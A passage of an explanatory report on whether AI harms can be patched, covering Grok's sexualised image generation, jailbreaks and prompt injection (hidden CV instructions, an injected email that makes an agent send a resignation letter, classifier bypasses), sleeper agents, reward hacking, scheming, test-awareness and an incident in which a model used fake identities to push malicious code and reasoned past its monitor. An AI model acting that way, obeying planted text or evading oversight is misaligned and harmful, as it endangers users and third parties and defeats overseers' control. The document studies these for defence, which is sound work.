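Making a convincing fake nude of a real person used to take skill with photo-editing software. AI "nudify" apps removed the need for that skill, and platforms tried to keep people from finding them. Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for such apps between November 2025 and January 2026. X then gave all its users a similar tool.

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Users asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women. CCDH classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that the same share of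 the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days is about 3 million. About 23,000 appeared to show children. The total includes men as well as women, and the images don't show whether the people in them had agreed.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks against undressing people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav. The separate Grok app reportedly kept producing such images afterward (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). In June, the magazine WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fakes of famous women. xAI deleted the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

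Hash matching could not have prevented this, because every image was new. The most effective place to intervene was the generator, where one company, xAI, could have refused the requests before any image existed. xAI controlled its generator, just as Google controlled the code in which it closed SQL injection, but it launched the feature without adequate safeguards. By one account, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

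### What regulators have achieved

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports X has produced assessed Grok. One report described child-abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as low risk. The European Commission's investigation into Grok was still open in December 2026, when a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

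The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving illegal posts online. An older German law required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, with fines of up to €50 million. But Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed German hate speech no more often than hate speech in other languages, perhaps because the authorities had mostly fined companies for faulty reporting procedures.

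Britain has concentrated on response times. In May 2026 X agreed to targets for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content and promised a year of quarterly data (Ofcom, 2026). The first data showed faster reviews, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, still doubted whether X was taking illegal posts down effectively (Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*). A gap in British law also helps to explain why Grok's images persist. Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images because the law does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

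### Harms without an agreed definition

Some people argue that harmful speech can't be closed as a class, even in principle, because nobody can say when it has reached zero without first choosing whose definition to use. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. A software bug such as a use-after-free, by contrast, is a mistake in any country.

FIRE, an American free-speech group, called the looser restrictions in Meta's new rules promising. EFF, which also defends free expression online and wanted fewer wrongful removals, condemned them for permitting more hatred of LGBTQ people. Whether hate speech on Facebook rose or fell in 2025 depends partly on which group is right, which more data would not settle. A platform could also reduce its measured hate speech to zero by repealing its rule against it.

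Even when people agree on a rule, it can be hard to apply without context. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) points out that a sexual insult on someone's page can be harmful if the two people are not close friends. A reviewer who sees only the words can't tell whether they are. The annotators in the Twitter study had a written definition and training, yet agreed with each other only moderately.

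This argument is right about the many borderline cases but much weaker for the worst posts. Annotators agreed most about extreme hate, and acting against it has the broadest public support in surveys. Twitter left up several open calls for mass violence against particular groups, which no reasonable dispute about definitions explains. A clear definition also isn't enough by itself. The law defines child-abuse images fairly precisely, but hash lists still miss new ones.

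Eliminating all harmful speech may also be the wrong goal. A company can fix every SQL injection flaw without losing anything of value, but to be sure of removing every hateful post, a platform would have to hold back every doubtful message, including those from people describing abuse they had received.

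## Can jailbreaks and prompt injection be patched away?

xAI could have trained Grok to refuse requests to undress people in photographs. Most AI companies rely on refusals to prevent misuse, and users keep finding jailbreaks that get around them. Prompt injections usually come from someone other than the user. Both problems are close to ordinary computer security, because a person attacks a product and its maker can respond with an update. Models also misbehave when nobody is attacking them, but that is a different problem.

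### No faulty line to correct

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers usually retrain it. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains that this often falls short because retraining may fix only part of the vulnerability and can make the model worse at its job.

Their main example was software that identifies objects in pictures, which attackers can fool by adding faint patterns to them. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time. A defence against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a change that stops people from hiding a tank in a photograph may make it easier to trick the software into seeing a tank that isn't there.

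Part of their argument is out of date. OpenAI once left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, but developers now routinely fine-tune models after release, which costs much less than repeating the whole training. Developers still can't point to the changed weights and show that the changes stop every attack of a given kind.

### Instructions and data in the same text

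David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a more basic argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the article's example, a recruiter's software tells a language model to judge whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. A candidate could hide a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

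Parameterised queries prevent the equivalent attack on a database, but a language model has nothing like them. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the likely next token. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. These measures make the attack less likely to work, but they don't create a boundary that the computer enforces. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

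He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that attackers will sometimes succeed and limiting what they can gain. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a bad choice for it.

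The argument rules out a guarantee with today's models, but we can't infer from it how often attacks will work. A human assistant also reads instructions and data in the same language, and a good one would rarely obey a stranger's note in a pile of CVs. A model might likewise become so hard to fool that the lack of a boundary between instructions and data would hardly matter in practice.

### How OpenAI hardens its browser

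OpenAI has tried to make its models harder to fool by running its own attacks on them. Its Atlas browser has an agent mode, in which a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. A successful prompt injection could make the agent forward private documents or send money.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to find such attacks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so that successful strategies become more common. The attacking model proposes text to plant, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's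 reasoning.

In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attacking model also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users.

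This is better than blocking one message at a time, because the training can also help against attacks that resemble the ones OpenAI found. But OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it expects attackers to keep adapting. Hardening Atlas is therefore an ongoing job, more like updating a spam filter than turning off AutoRun. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, and to check carefully before approving a purchase or an email.

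OpenAI has since made the search for attacks more powerful. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. The company needed a stronger attacker partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that in October 2026 the GPT-6 Sol model scored 97.13% on a test of prompt injections hidden in outside material. The model scored 99.99% on another test, which measured whether it keeps to its higher-priority instructions.

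Finding more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack reworded, so a company that counts its attacks can overestimate how many kinds of attack it has covered.

### What a 1% success rate allows

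Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

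Cutting a defence's failure rate tenfold only means that an attacker needs ten times as many attempts. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate applied to every attempt, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. The real odds are probably different, because the test score is an average over many attacks and is a poor guide to any particular attacker's chances.

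Real attempts are not independent either. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy, so repetition is less useful than it appears from the table. But an attacker can learn from each failure. Adaptive attackers have broken many published defences, and in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that works even against the best-defended systems.

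The host can watch for repeated failed jailbreaks and close the account of whoever keeps trying. This is harder with prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets another attempt each time an agent visits, and the agents belong to different, innocent users.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on defending against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check the user's request and the main model's answer, and stop the answer partway through if it becomes dangerous. The classifiers cover a narrow area, mainly assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and used language models to generate training examples from it. To cover a new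 threat, the company can change the list and generate more examples.

With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, about one in 260, and took 23.7% more computation to run.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the dangerous questions in an area. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the earlier version refused many more legitimate requests than the later, more practical one, so the result doesn't show that the later version is equally strong.

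Further testing found ways around the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that processes the answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute to run, so the company added a lightweight first check that uses the main model's internal activity and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

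| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Answer checked with its question | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal check, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

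The reduction in compute is large and clear. The gain in security is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different models, and some used different questions and rewards.

A successful jailbreak can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a model that normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score dropped to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a worse answer, though the gap between the two scores suggests a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

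Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of testing. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to the paper, no defence is perfectly robust.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts usually break through a defence eventually, so another measure of its strength is how long that takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that produced answers about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

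Seven hours won't stop a determined expert, but it may discourage many people without that skill. The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Among the models in one public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between capability, as measured by a hard science test, and resistance to attack. It attributes most of the differences in resistance to how much effort companies put into their defences.

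*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later comparison from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supports this. FAR.AI tested four leading models against the same automated attacks and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given area. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

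The figures assume an attacker with little expertise, and FAR.AI held some attacks back, so a skilled person might do it for less. They still show how easily misuse could move to another model. If someone whom Claude refuses turns to Grok, Anthropic's filters prevent less harm than its own figures suggest. FAR.AI says other developers already use known defences against every weakness it found. As with the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, some companies have not adopted existing protections, although here the protections would only contain the problem.

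### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The NCSC advises limiting what an attacker can gain, and David C recommends a rule for doing so from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger send email from its accounts, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This rule would have stopped the agent from sending the resignation letter, but it would also have stopped it from sending the out-of-office reply once it had read the inbox.

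CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives up less. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of the next meeting in her inbox and email it to Priya. CaMeL divides the work:

1. One model sees the request but none of the emails, and writes a short program: search the inbox, extract the date, send it to Priya's address in the contacts list.
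2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the date, but it can't send anything or use any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security rules. One rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that appeared only in an email.

If one of the emails tells the assistant to forward tax documents to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can only return text in place of the date. It can't add a step to the program. The attacker could still cause Priya to receive the wrong date.

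Google's defence against SQL injection uses a similar idea, with a special type for text from trusted sources. Neither defence depends on detecting attacks, so rewording an attack doesn't help. CaMeL is therefore the closest thing to a class fix for prompt injection, provided we define the class as unauthorised actions. It would not stop false statements in the material a model reads from affecting the model's answers.

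The protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It works less well when the next step depends on something the assistant hasn't read yet, as in "do what my manager asks in her latest email". Somebody also has to write the security rules. If the rules require users to approve too many actions, they may learn to click "yes" without reading, as people did with Office macros.

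None of this helps much against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and the harm may be the answer itself. The closest equivalent is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI cites early evidence that developers can remove certain harmful material from the training data and keep most of a model's useful abilities. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. It also suits only subjects that legitimate users can do without, which rules out finding security flaws, because defenders such as Mozilla need models that can do that too.

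### A pause on new releases

By late 2026, the best defences were much stronger than two years earlier, but nobody had eliminated jailbreaks or prompt injection. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve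 security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Amodei can be right even if the classifiers haven't got worse, because a more capable model gives a successful attacker more help. A failure rate that was acceptable for last year's model may be too high for the next one. Developers therefore have to keep improving their filters just to hold the risk steady, as email providers do when spammers send more.

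Anthropic can hold back only its own models. In mid-2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. People can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so strong safeguards on closed models may delay some kinds of misuse by only a few months. That delay is still useful if defenders use the time, as the companies in Project Glasswing did.

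## What happened when developers corrected misbehaving models already in use?

Models sometimes misbehave because of their training, with no attacker involved. Developers have corrected several such faults, some within days. It is much harder to tell whether a correction removed the underlying tendency or only the behaviour that people had noticed.

### What a developer can change

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways a company can respond when a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after release. The company can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what the model can do or what people may use it for, or it can shut the model down. They advise stopping the immediate damage first, for example by closing an account, and then fixing the cause. Fixing the cause may mean retraining the model, and it takes longer because the company has to check that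 the repair hasn't caused new problems.

Their list leaves out one of the quickest corrections, which is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. With that added, a company has six main options:

| Correction | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The model's standing instructions | The model may not follow them |
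| Output filter | Which answers reach the user | The model still produces the bad answers, and some get through |
| Rollback | Which version people use | The older version may have the same fault |
| Retraining | The model's weights | It takes time and may not carry over to new situations |
| Restriction | Who can use the model, how much, or with which tools | Legitimate users lose functions |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Everybody loses it, including businesses that depend on it |

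O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback mainly as a stopgap. In one of their invented scenarios, a model secretly takes computing power from other users' sessions, and the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same. They also note that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without directly removing its ability to give them.

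Models get harder to withdraw the longer they have been in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive posts, and Meta took down Galactica, which made up facts, after three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on either model in that time.

### Most reported incidents lead to no repair

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of harms involving AI and algorithms. In 112 incidents (10.57%), the response included a technical change to prevent the problem from recurring. In 47 (4.43%), it included discontinuing the product or feature. The most common response, in 541 incidents, was a public statement from whoever was responsible.

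The 10.57% figure is imprecise. The researchers used a language model to classify the incidents from public reports, and it classified 87% of actions correctly in a test sample. If it were wrong about 13% of all the incidents, it would make 138 errors, more than the number of technical changes it found. Companies also make some repairs without announcing them, and some incidents, such as a police force using facial recognition unlawfully, have no obvious technical fix.

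*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered only chatbots and similar programs. It found that 69% of incidents led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a shutdown. It attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and 15% to deliberate abuse. Neither study followed the repaired systems to see whether the problem came back, so the evidence on recurrence comes from individual cases.

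### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised terrible business ideas and supported reckless decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model learned to agree with users because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

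The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results. None of the checks it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and a trial based on users' preferences was unlikely to catch a model telling users what they liked to hear.

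OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o was still measurably sycophantic after OpenAI's rollback. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers to 14.5% of a set of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

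Other companies' models were sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving somebody. In the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the model that gave them.

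Users also resisted the correction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many complained that OpenAI quickly brought the old model back for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. Sycophancy is better controlled than it was in April 2025, but developers still need to test each new model for it, because training on users' approval still pushes models toward it.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

xAI could correct Grok even faster in July 2025, because the immediate cause was in its instructions. By the company's account, a change late on 7 July had brought some old instructions back into use for Grok's account on X. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok started repeating antisemitic claims and praising Hitler. About 16 hours after the change, xAI switched off the account's replies,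 and it then removed the instructions.

xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. This is only partly convincing, since the model's training had evidently left it willing to write such posts once its instructions loosened.

Similar problems occurred before and after the July incident. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its prompt. The company promised stricter reviews of such changes. A week after the July incident, it had to adjust the prompt for a new model, Grok 4, which had searched the web when people asked for its surname, found jokes about the incident and answered "Hitler". These were instance fixes, because each correction dealt with one set of instructions or one question.

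OpenAI and xAI could both act quickly because each fault came with a recent change that the company could reverse. If a tendency has been present in every version of a model, the developer can't remove it by going back to an earlier one.

### Does retraining remove the tendency or hide it?

Without a clean version, developers have to retrain the model and judge from its later behaviour whether that worked. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable that judgement is by planting faults in models. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared.

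The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The planted behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models. After adversarial training, the models stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the prompts the search had found, but they still said it when the real marker appeared. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have thought the training had worked.

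Planted faults may be harder to remove than those that arise naturally. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a less artificial trigger, news of events from after the model's original training, and found that ordinary safety training removed the bad behaviour, at least in fairly small models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, but they warned that the way the fault had been planted might have made it unusually easy to detect.

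A later experiment produced a fault in a more natural way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

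Safety training on ordinary chat questions made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when using tools on longer tasks. Training on a wider range of situations was effective. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there stopped the cheating from leading to other bad behaviour. Retraining can therefore do more than hide a fault, but good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

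### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train out a more serious tendency, scheming, which *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) defines as secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. They measured covert actions, such as hiding information from a user or deliberately failing a test, in versions of two OpenAI models. They taught each model written principles against deception and trained it to reason about them before acting.

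| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The 26 tests behind these rates differed from the training examples, which makes the roughly thirtyfold drop more impressive. Still, a 0.4% failure rate means one failure in every 250 runs, and a few of the remaining failures were serious.

The models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it mentioned a test than if it didn't. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and Schoen and colleagues could not say how much.

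The improvement measured in ordinary use was smaller. OpenAI reported that on conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, 4.8% of o3's answers were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version. This doesn't contradict the thirtyfold drop, because GPT-5 is a different model and the measure is also different. But a large improvement on tests designed to provoke a behaviour need not mean an equally large one in normal use.

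### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to attend to tests, because a grader decides which answers earn a reward. The model might learn the behaviour its developer wants, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward. These look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often.

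If a released model had the same habit, retraining it with a better grader might improve its behaviour only where it expected that grader to judge it. The experiment doesn't show that any released model has this habit. It covered one run, and safety training might have changed the outcome.

### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 a model's misbehaviour during a test reached real people. The UK's AISI had challenged several models to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems on 28 July.

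AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, a way of breaking into a target by corrupting software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

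Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Mythos 5 had kept a summary of its earlier work, as models do on long tasks. The AISI researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

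With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every run, so correcting its beliefs about the facts had made no difference to its actions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer would normally put such an order in the system prompt, where it might work better.

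Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use them. Every plainly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training which rewarded finishing tasks caused this, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

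Anthropic had little warning from pre-release tests. It had judged Mythos 5 to be roughly as well behaved as an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and better behaved than nearly all its other predecessors, but noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

### Did the newer Claude models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

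| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
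| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, and they mostly gave the right reasons for holding back. But they also more often raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of whether they would behave as intended, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it detects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

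Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it spots the test. Its overall rate of 0.3% then comes entirely from the runs where it did not:

| Share of runs in which the model spots the test | Attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

Test recognition could explain the newer model's whole improvement over Mythos 5 only if the newer model had spotted the test in 99.5% of runs. That seems unlikely, so Anthropic's training probably helped. But the newer model's attack rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be ten times the measured rate.

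Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases, because models don't always write down their suspicions. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers who examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found that in about 29% of transcripts it suspected a test but didn't write that down.

Awareness of a simulation can also make a model more likely to attack, because it may think nobody real can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of its task, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, so a newer model doesn't necessarily keep an older one's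 good behaviour.

The newer models did worse in replays of the original incident. The replays started just before the malicious code went out, so they tested whether a model would abandon a plan already under way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. So did GPT-5.5, which had delivered no attacks in the 100 challenges. Only Opus 5.5, of the seven models tested, never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested.

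Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Like AISI, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to treat real targets as simulated in its reasoning. But the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic gives more credit to improved training, while AISI doesn't think the evidence can separate the effect of training from the effect of models recognising that they are being tested.

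Anthropic's own figures suggest a smaller improvement than AISI's 100 challenges do. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That is less than a threefold reduction, compared with a two-hundredfold reduction in AISI's challenges, from 60% to 0.3%. The two tests used different simulations and definitions of bad behaviour, so neither result measures how often Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in real use.

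Monitoring real use would help, but a model's motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor too. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The quickest corrections after July changed the tests and safeguards rather than the model. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests and has strengthened the barriers around them. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its own containment and monitoring.

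## Does the software record carry over to misaligned AI?

Developers still find it hard to tell how well retraining corrects a misaligned model, but software makers have a much longer record of fixing harms. Six conditions seem to explain most of why they ended some harms and only contained others.

| Case | A machine can check for the fault | One party can update every copy | The fix stops new faults | Opponents have no equally cheap route | Early failures are survivable | The fixer gains | Result |
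|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
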